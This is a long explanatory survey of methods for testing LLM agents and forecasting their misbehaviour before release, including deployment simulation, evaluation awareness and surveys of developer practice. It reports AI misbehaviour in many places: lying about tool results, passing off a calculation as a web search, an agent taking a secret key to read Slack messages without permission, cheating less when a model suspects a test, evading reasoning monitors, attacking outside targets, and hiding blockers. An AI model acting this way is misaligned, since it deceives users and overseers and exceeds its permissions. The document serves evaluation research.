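Much of an agent is ordinary code that passes messages between the model and the tools, and engineers can test that code without paying to run a model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. They replace the model with a mock, a small program with the same interface that returns replies written by the developer. Assertions then check the trajectory, for example that the agent called a particular tool with a particular phone number.

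One of the two examples is a prototype assistant for drivers. In one test, a customer gives a new phone number, and the assertions require the agent to look up the customer and update the record with that number. Because the assertions check tool calls and not wording, the test works in another language once someone translates the customer's message. Another test uses mocked replies for the greeting and a scan of the car, to make sure the conversation reaches the point the developer wants to test. The real model then takes over and has to list the free appointments and book one for fitting winter tires.

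The second example is an agent that helps engineers diagnose failures in cloud systems. One test requires it to look up the system's architecture before it reads the error logs, because different services produce similar errors. Another test mocks the tools instead of the model. The mocked tools return results that describe a faulty network rule, so nobody has to break a real system.

Kohl and colleagues arrange their tests in a pyramid, with many cheap tests of single components at the bottom, fewer tests of how components work together in the middle, and a few tests of the whole agent at the top. Each level runs only if the one below it passes. They report that developers found faults earlier and diagnosed them faster, but they didn't measure this and say that doing so would take a large study. Their tests of a driver assistant covered 96% of its code, but this figure doesn't measure how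 much of the model's behaviour the tests exercised.

A mocked reply can't show what the real model would do. If a developer scripts the model to call a tool that searches for events in Munich, then asserts that the agent ran that search, the test checks only that the code passed the call on correctly.

### Replaying a recorded failure

Replies recorded from a real run are more realistic than invented ones. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every model reply, tool result and routing decision in a run. A developer can then replay the run, taking some steps from the recording and executing the others with new code. In one of its six examples, the model turns a request to sell about $1,000 of stock into an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays that order and runs the corrected trading tool, which should refuse it.

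Chawla and Koul made 192 mutants of the six corrected tools. Replaying every step detected none of them, because the tool's code never ran. Running the tool live detected 51. Among the 141 undetected mutants, 110 did not change how the tool handled the recorded request, and 31 changed only details that the test ignores, such as a status label. None of the 141 allowed the recorded unsafe action. The examples are simple, with three steps each and a fixed program in place of the model, and Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, corrections and tests together. The experiment shows that the method works as intended, but not how many faults it would catch in practice.

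For the airline, a recording of the chat in which the agent gave Bob's reservation an extra bag could test some changes but not others:

| Change | Can the recording test it? |
|---|---|
| The baggage tool now refuses if the user ids differ | Yes, if the tool runs live |
| New code passes the tool's arguments on | Yes, if that code runs live |
| The agent has shorter instructions | No, the replies came from the old ones |
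| The agent uses a new model | No, the replies came from the old one |

Even in the first case, the replay has a natural end. Once the new tool refuses, the model's next recorded reply, that the bag is on the reservation, no longer fits. From there the test has to stop or use a live model. (Companies also replay past user conversations with a new model to forecast its behaviour after release, which requires live replies throughout.)

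### A schedule with costs

Suppose the airline has 500 ordinary tests and ten critical ones, and its engineers make 20 changes a day. At the 14.5 cents per conversation that Barres and colleagues paid, a three-stage schedule would cost:

| When | What runs | Conversations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | Component tests and replays with no live model | 0 | $0 |
| Every day | 100 ordinary tests once, critical tests 10 times each | 200 | $29 |
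| Release candidate | All ordinary tests 5 times, critical tests 300 times each | 5,500 | $798 |

Testing over ten working days and for one release candidate costs about $1,090. Running the last stage after each of the 200 changes made in that time would cost about $160,000. Neither figure includes the cost of judges or of the people who read the failed runs.

The 100 daily runs are about enough to detect a drop in the pass rate from 90% to 80% if the old rate is well established. If the airline draws the 100 tests at random each day, any one test has an 11% chance of not running at all in ten days. Running a critical test ten times gives a 65% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one run out of ten.

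For the release candidate, the airline wants to detect a fall from 90% to 88% on the same 500 tests. If the tests' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, this takes about 2,480 runs of each version, so five runs of each test, or 2,500 in total, are enough. The table counts only the new version's runs because the airline can reuse stored runs of the old one. The airline runs each critical test 300 times because, by the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 1% on the test's failure rate. Sequential stopping could shorten this stage if the candidate is clearly bad.

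Running the daily stage first also saves money. It costs $29 and, if one release candidate in five would fail it, saves an average of $160.

The airline could also run the full suite on a fixed day. Ayyad and colleagues describe a team that does so before each weekly release and tests a subset on every change in between. The team then uses the new trajectories from the weekly run to choose the next subset.

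### Tuning an agent to its tests

A team that keeps using the same tests may unintentionally fit its agent to them. Suppose the airline writes 20 equally good versions of its instructions, runs each on 100 tests and keeps the one with the highest score. If each score has a random error of 3 points, the highest will be about 5.6 points above the true pass rate on average. The airline will think it has found an improvement, although that version scored higher only by chance.

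Running the winner again on the same tests would expose that kind of luck, but not a change that works only on those tests. For example, a new instruction might stop Alice from adding a bag to Bob's booking but not from changing his flight. Detecting this requires hidden tests, which the developers haven't seen.

Hidden tests also become less useful once developers know how a candidate did on them, because the result can influence what they build next. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, confirming that a candidate was better took about 1,000 runs and three hours, and used up the set of hidden tasks. The project used one such set twice, and its developers built their third candidate after they knew the first result on it. By the end, its experiments had used 479 of its 579 validated tasks. These figures don't measure how much the reuse inflated the scores.

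Test generators make replacement tests easier to write. A tool like AgenTest can start from the rule that customers may change only their own bookings and produce new customers, reservations and ways of asking. The new tests may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the airline should run both the old and new versions of the agent on them instead of comparing the new version's results with last month's pass rate. The airline can keep the frozen critical tests because they check the exact behaviours it wants to know about, but it should add hidden variants of each.

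A chosen subset also goes out of date. *cua-speedrun* tested its subsets on agents not used to select them, but still warns that the subsets may need rechecking as agents improve. If full runs are infrequent, Ayyad and colleagues advise using only the two or three most recent ones to choose the subset, because older trajectories may no longer reflect how the agent behaves.

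## Forecasts compared with behaviour after release

The experiments described so far can show that a method finds faults, but not how often users will encounter them. To learn that, a developer has to compare a forecast with what happens after release.

OpenAI has compared forecasts with behaviour after release for several of the models behind ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, a method that uses an unreleased model to replay past conversations.

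### Replaying past conversations

The method has five steps:

1. A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and removes everything after it, including the current model's reply.
2. The new model, called the candidate, writes its own reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
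4. For each known kind, a judge with fixed instructions reads the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge reads live conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose a customer asked the airline in a past chat how much it costs to change a flight. The airline gives the new agent that chat, up to and including the question, and the agent answers. If the agent invents a fee in 30 out of 100,000 such answers, the airline forecasts the same rate after release.

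The airline can read the count as a forecast because the messages were chosen at random. Test suites usually over-represent difficult requests. OpenAI's regular safety tests include a set called Challenging Prompts, made of real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.2 gave an unsafe answer to 3.9% of those about sexual content and 4.7% of those about self-harm. In live use, the rates were 88.7 and 5.0 per 100,000 replies. The test rate was about 44 times the live rate for sexual content and 940 times for self-harm, so no single factor converts test rates into live rates. Elicitation rates have the same problem.

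### Four releases and 1.3 million conversations

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were the versions that reason before they answer. GPT-5 checked the conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or feeding a user's delusions. The other nine include lying about tool results and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

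The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the live results already existed. For GPT-5.4, they filed their forecasts and analysis plan in a public registry on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, one day before they first looked at the live results. The main results use these later forecasts, which were blind to the outcome but made after the release.

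### How far off the forecasts were

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Produces hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| States facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
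| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Passes off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row was the most accurate. Lies about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The forecast in the last row was the least accurate. The problem tripled, but the forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and, compared with the old rate, implied that the problem would nearly disappear.

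OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. The other five were all too low, which is the dangerous direction for a release decision. A team that doubled every forecast to be safe would still have underestimated those five, and the forecast for false web searches would have been too low even if quadrupled.

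Assuming that nothing will change is a forecast that takes much less work. Based on the published rates, using GPT-5.2's live rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 also gives a median error of about 1.5, and its worst error is a factor of about 5. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this baseline, but their planned statistical test did not support this (p = 0.66).

They point out that the simulation did better where it mattered, coming closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of "no change" must be wrong by at least that factor in all 11, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much. Still, only the simulation can give warning of a change, as it did with the lies. A developer could reasonably start from the old rate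 and investigate when the simulation predicts a large rise.

The simulation forecast live rates somewhat better than Challenging Prompts did, coming closer in six of nine categories. The researchers turned the Challenging Prompts scores into forecasts by fitting a line for each category through the scores and live rates of the three earlier models. In one of the six categories, illegal but non-violent conduct, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the test prompts, so the fitted line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the live rate was 11.4.

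The overall advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat the result as confirmed. With the forecasts they filed before the release, the advantage was not significant (p = 0.13).

### Where the figure of 92% comes from

Press coverage focused mainly on a different result, how often the simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would grow or shrink. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that it did so 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives the same figures for GPT-5.4.

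The paper's 92% is 12 out of 13 cases, and its 54% is 7 out of 13. The 13 cases come from three successive releases, and GPT-5.4 contributed four of the cases. They cover only forbidden-content categories that Challenging Prompts also cover and whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%).

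With 13 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from 67% to 99%. The simulation and the baseline disagreed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. A significant difference at the 5% level under McNemar's test would require six such cases. Three of the five concern extremist content, where every model scored zero on the test prompts, so the baseline predicted no change and the researchers counted this as wrong. The result is encouraging, but 13 cases are too few to show that the simulation is right 90% of the time.

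### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live service, or because people's conversations have changed since the researchers sampled them. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations from live use. Because the model and conversations were the same as in live use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation.

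The researchers suspect that most of the largest errors came from the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software that runs ChatGPT. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers have since fixed the problem, but they haven't yet published forecasts that show how much the fix helped.

Changes in the conversations caused smaller errors. In most categories, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the model's instructions. The researchers sampled from each model's whole period of use, and they now think that sampling from the most recent weeks would have been better.

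The same judge produces the forecast and the live rate, so these errors measure only how well the simulation predicts the judge's verdicts. Several categories also depend on the judge reading the model's private reasoning, for example to see that the model knew a statement was false. If future models reveal less in their reasoning, both rates will fall without any improvement in behaviour.

### A misbehaviour that nobody had listed

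GPT-5.1 showed a new behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. No test covered this because no earlier model was known to do it.

Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and found that the audit would have revealed the behaviour in advance. The conversations they replayed came from GPT-5, so the behaviour could only have come from the new model. But this is a single success, achieved in hindsight on a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers call it limited evidence.

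For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. The audit of some 700,000 live conversations found none. At that rate, a new behaviour would appear about 20 times in the sample. The result supports the prediction only if the audit would detect any behaviour that appears at least ten times, which the researchers assumed but did not test.

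### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

ChatGPT conversations are easy to replay because most consist of text. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and their results depend on files, servers and websites that have since changed. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could do the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model invent the tool results. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and gave the second model four aids:

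- the original trajectory, so that an identical call gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another model the beginning of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

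When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this simulation, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. The researchers then replayed the tasks with GPT-5.5, which misbehaved more in most categories. The published results don't include a comparison of that forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release. For coding agents, the evidence therefore shows that the simulation is realistic, but not how accurate its forecasts are.

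OpenAI now uses the method on its newest agents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a simulation with 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The judge flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them with GPT-6 Astra and in 73 with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user had asked the agent to find out why notifications arrived twice. The agent took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

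The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to attribute to chance. Serious cases were still so rare that a suite of 500 tasks drawn from the same traffic would probably have contained none with either model.

### Whether a model knows that it is in a test

A forecast from tests is reliable only if the model behaves in the tests as it would with users. Developers began to worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, when statements to that effect started to appear in model outputs. In October 2025, *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported such statements from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 during testing.

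Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. First, they gave complete trajectories to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional tests, including public sets of programming and mathematics problems, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100%. The copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style wording or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". In most of the live conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

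A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the other two measures were based on what GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning as it worked. It wrote that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of live conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests. It reasoned more generally about how it might be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming, in 0.12% of live conversations and 62% to 76% of those test runs. On both measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate.

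The Decoder concluded that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested". That seems fair for GPT-5.2, but in that measurement GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations. In a real forecast, the candidate model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, so it might notice that it is being tested.

The close match that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 may not hold for stronger models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original trajectories. Several models produced the original trajectories, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the models rather than flaws in the simulation. OpenAI also found that metagaming was about equally common in live and simulated coding work.

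The rates are far higher on purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of its samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. The figure was 50.6% at Astra's highest effort. Apollo saw little misbehaviour but concluded that this was not substantial evidence of good alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

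The trend continued in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for those models, relays the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects future versions always to be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course, though this extrapolates a long way from two models. A more immediate problem is that GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and most of these awareness figures come from reading that reasoning. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible there. If the measured rate falls, a model could therefore have stopped thinking about tests or merely stopped writing about them.

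### Whether awareness changes what a model does

A model's suspicion that it is being tested does harm only if it changes the model's behaviour. The cleanest way to check is to change only what the model believes. In November 2026, peralice ran two Anthropic models on a task that tempts an agent to cheat, with and without an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

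This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. The added line is also blunter than the hints in most tests. But the effect on Fable 5.2 is large enough to mislead a team deciding whether to release it. If the team's test was as recognisable as that line, they would measure a cheating rate of 7%, when the same model cheats about five times as often without the line. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and about its grader's ability have a causal effect on whether it fakes the completion of a task.

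The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is indirect. OpenAI excluded every simulated coding task in which either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested. In the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain its better behaviour, though unstated awareness could.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post, points out that the rate of misconduct fell from 55.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with Astra on a security test that baits the agent with an unauthorised way to get the answer, but only halved in the more realistic coding simulation. The post suggests that training may have removed the specific behaviours behind a recent security incident and left the underlying tendency in place. The same pattern would appear if Astra recognised the baited test more easily than the coding tasks, and these figures don't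 show which explanation is correct.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified the flaws that showed it was. The institute notes that if Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. But models from other companies have wrongly called real environments simulated before exceeding their limits, so a model's belief that its environment is fake doesn't guarantee that its actions are safe.

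### What past conversations cannot show

Simulation can only find misbehaviour that occurs in the sample. OpenAI says that its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, 200,000 replayed messages have a 37% chance of containing no case. By the rule of three, finding no cases shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 67,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would occur about once a day in a product with ten million daily conversations, but a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of finding it.

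Williams and colleagues suggest one remedy, which is to replay more of the risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling, as a team can when it picks hard test cases more often than easy ones. They haven't tried it yet. It also wouldn't help with failures that no past conversation could trigger, so those still require tests built to provoke rare and severe behaviour.

The method also assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. It replays a single reply, so it leaves out how the user responds. If a new version is more flattering, users may confide more in it, and later replies may go wrong in ways the first did not. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, which is reassuring for small steps such as GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues say their results shouldn't be taken to cover a sudden jump in capability,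 which would bring requests nobody made before.

A new product has no past conversations. An airline about to launch its first agent could replay chats between customers and its human staff, but customers may write differently to a machine, and the staff may have used tools that the agent lacks. The airline has to rely on written and simulated tests until real chats accumulate. At 50,000 chats a week, it would take four weeks to collect a sample as large as the one OpenAI used for its GPT-5.4 forecasts.

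The airline can't use OpenAI's rates either, even if its agent runs on the same model. The sample excluded business accounts, Codex, all traffic from other companies' software, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. The rates therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT users, while an airline's customers make different requests to an agent with different instructions.

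### Repeating the method with public conversations

Only the developer of a model has its users' conversations, so an outside auditor can't repeat OpenAI's forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with a public substitute, WildChat, which is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT's models of the time and agreed to have their conversations published.

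They took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in live use. The conversations were two to three years out of date, and about two-thirds had at most two user messages. About 3% contained only a greeting.

Forecasts made with WildChat were less accurate than those made with OpenAI's own recent data, but still informative. In a comparison by Williams and colleagues covering three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual forecasts could be far off, with 95% of them falling within a factor of 11 of the actual value in either direction.

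The replay also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in live use. An outside auditor could therefore have found this without access to private conversations, though the judge in these tests could read the model's reasoning, which companies usually don't share. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misconduct such as lying about tools rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for one category, presenting uncertain information as certain, which makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

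Forecasts from WildChat are least accurate for misbehaviour closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors in six such categories about 37 times as large as those in the others. That seems inconsistent with their average of 3.6, because these six make up most of the categories in that average, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The cause is clearer, since WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. No comparable public collection of agents' work was available to test.

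Public conversations make it possible to compare models from different companies, which can't share private data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat messages, and a judge looked for anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that searches for bad behaviour using invented scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these 11 models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

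Models rank similarly on everyday chats and on scenarios about deception or sabotage, which is surprising. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations, and don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary conversation may also behave well when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking is much evidence of how models behave in the dangerous cases. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order, but both judges could share the same bias.

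## Surveys and case reports on testing and release decisions

Experiments show what a testing method can find, but not how many teams use it or how they decide whether to release an agent. To learn that, researchers read the tests in open-source projects and question developers. Companies also sometimes describe their own practices.

*Tangent*, a study by Pan, Stennett and colleagues (2026), found that only about 7 to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects check security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. Most of these tests concern security, and far fewer check speed or whether the agent recovers when a tool fails. Huo and colleagues cite the 7 to 8% figure, and Rangeet Pan is an author of both papers.

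### What developers test

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, found security or safety tests in 60.5% of 157 popular open-source agent projects. This is compatible with the 7 to 8% in *Tangent*, which is a share of tests rather than of projects. A project with 500 ordinary tests and one security test counts toward the 60.5%.

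| Kind of test | Projects that have it |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial scenarios | 78 (49.7%) |
| Tests for prompt injection and similar attacks | 8 (5.1%) |

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or email, hoping that an agent will obey them. In 45 projects, the reviewers found a way for such content to influence a command or another sensitive action. Of these projects, 97.8% (apparently 44) had no test for the problem.

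Safeguards were more common than tests of them. Of the 148 projects in which a model could run commands on the computer, 92.6% had some form of approval or authorisation and 69.6% had a sandbox. Dai and colleagues stress that the presence of a safeguard doesn't show that it works. They couldn't see developers' private tests, and they didn't measure how often two reviewers would classify the same project the same way.

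Developers mostly test the parts of an agent that behave like ordinary software. Hasan, Li and colleagues examined 39 frameworks and 439 applications in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (2025). Tools and workflows received more than 70% of the testing effort, while the part in which the model plans its actions received less than 5%. Only about 1% of the tests covered prompts, the instructions given to the model. If an airline with a similar test suite shortened its agent's instructions and the agent stopped checking user IDs as a result, every test could still pass.

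A low share of tests doesn't necessarily mean neglect, since one full conversation can exercise more of an agent than dozens of small tests. The engineers at BMW and Amazon deliberately run few tests of the whole agent. But a 1% share is hard to justify for instructions that affect every run.

Tests also leave large gaps in the ordinary code around the model. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied this code in ten widely used agents. They traced which lines depend on the model's output, such as those that read a requested tool call and look up the tool. On average, the projects' own tests executed 44% of these lines and caught 34% of the mutants (small, deliberate faults) planted in them. The share of mutants caught ranged from 4% for RD-Agent, which automates data science, to 71% for the coding agent Kimi Code.

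Xiong and colleagues argue that code that depends on the model gets too little attention, but its test coverage was similar to that of the projects as a whole. Tests covered 44% of its lines and 41% of its branches, compared with 49% and 37% across the whole projects.

Agent code is hard to test because a test has to imitate a model's reply in exactly the format the code expects, with a valid session and a registered tool. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that accounts for these requirements. Its tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs, while the best general-purpose generator detected 2. It also found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, and developers have confirmed 69 of them.

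Companies may work differently from open-source projects. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026) combines 20 case studies with a survey that includes 86 people working on deployed systems. A retitled version, *Characterizing Agents in Production*, reports 306 respondents in total. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The study first appeared in December 2025, so agents may now run much longer unattended. Frequent human intervention is a safeguard that a count of test files would miss, but it becomes weaker as agents take on longer tasks.

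No agreed standard defines when an agent's test suite is sufficient. According to Huo and colleagues, developers rely on their own judgement when they add edge cases, sample trajectories, group similar queries or choose an acceptable failure rate. Two teams can therefore both report that every test passed even though one tested far more than the other. Until there is a standard, the airline could at least record which of its written rules have a test, how often each test ran, and what share of planted faults the suite detected.

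### A checklist for deployment

Huo and colleagues turn their advice into ten questions for an organisation that wants to deploy an agent:

| Phase | Question | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Do you record trajectories? | Keep them searchable for at least the whole rollout |
| | Do you know how agents fail in your field? | Have experts review a sample of trajectories |
| | Have you set acceptance criteria? | Cover correctness, safety and compliance over many runs |
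| | Have you tested the whole workflow in a realistic copy of the live system? | Check the answer and every change to files and databases |
| | Can people review and undo actions? | Decide which actions need approval and which need later review |
| Early use | Do you monitor trajectories? | Set alerts for unusual tool calls and repeated failures |
| | Can users report failures? | Link each report to its trajectory |
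| | Do you intervene in failing runs? | Have the agent retry, or restart it from the fault |
| Later use | Do you store lessons from past runs? | Update the agent's instructions, memory or tools |
| | Do you measure how thorough your testing is? | Report the variety of trajectories and failures covered |

The emphasis on trajectories is well founded, because checking only the final database would have missed about 60% of the runs with a violation in Quan and colleagues' experiment. The advice to set criteria over many runs is also sound.

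The checklist doesn't help a team choose the number of runs or an acceptable failure rate. It has no questions about how often the oracle is wrong or whether the new version is worse than the current one. The question about thoroughness comes last, after release, although a team needs the answer earlier to interpret passing tests.

Retrying actions and storing lessons from past runs can both create new risks. If an agent has already charged a customer's card, a retry may charge it again, so the team should allow retries only for actions that are safe to repeat. Storing lessons creates a new version of the agent. Huo and colleagues advise checking that the agent improves on similar tasks, but a lesson about refunds could also make it worse at cancellations, which only a regression suite would reveal.

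The checklist is expert advice, and Huo and colleagues don't compare organisations that follow it with organisations that don't.

### Two companies' own accounts

Salesforce's developer blog describes how Agentforce, its platform for building agents, generates tests from documents that an agent already uses. In the blog's example, a hotel's agent uses a list of answers to common questions, such as whether the hotel allows pets. The developer chooses how many tests to create, and the platform extracts questions and expected answers from the documents. Several tests can cover the same question in different words, because guests rarely use the document's wording. The developer then reviews and runs the tests, all of which the agent passes in this example.

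This takes little work and finds answers that the agent fails to look up or gets wrong. However, the same documents supply both the agent's answer and the expected one. If the hotel changed its checkout time and forgot to update the list, the agent would give the old time and pass. The tests also don't include questions that the documents don't cover, and comparing answers doesn't show whether the agent booked the right room. Salesforce is describing its own product, and it gives no figures on how many faults these tests catch.

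Anthropic bases its guide on its own products and its work with customers. It recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures instead of waiting to collect hundreds. It argues that changes to an agent early in development tend to have large effects, so a small sample is enough to detect them.

Small test suites can reliably detect only large drops in pass rate. If the old version passes 90% of the time and each version runs 50 tasks once, the formula for comparing two versions shows that the new version's pass rate must fall to about 67% for the team to catch the drop nine times in ten. With 20 tasks, it must fall to about 52%. Suites this small can catch a tool that has stopped working, but Anthropic acknowledges that mature agents need larger ones.

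One of Anthropic's examples shows how much a faulty test can understate an agent's performance. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and ran the model with less restrictive surrounding code, the score rose to 95%. If release had required a score of 90%, these changes would have reversed a decision to block the model.

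Anthropic recommends writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and preparing a reference solution that passes. It also recommends partial credit, for example when a support agent verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund. Partial credit helps developers see progress, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to release an agent, because credit for correct steps could hide an error such as charging the wrong card.

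Anthropic says that work on its coding agent, Claude Code, began with feedback from employees and users, and that it added automated tests later. Its account is therefore not evidence that the tests made the first release safer. Anthropic describes automated tests as one of several layers, along with monitoring, user reports, experiments on live traffic and people reading transcripts.

### A release with mixed results

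OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

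An agent that doesn't report an obstacle can do more damage than one that openly fails its task. If an airline's agent can't open the current price list and quotes last year's price without mentioning the problem, the customer has no reason to check the price.

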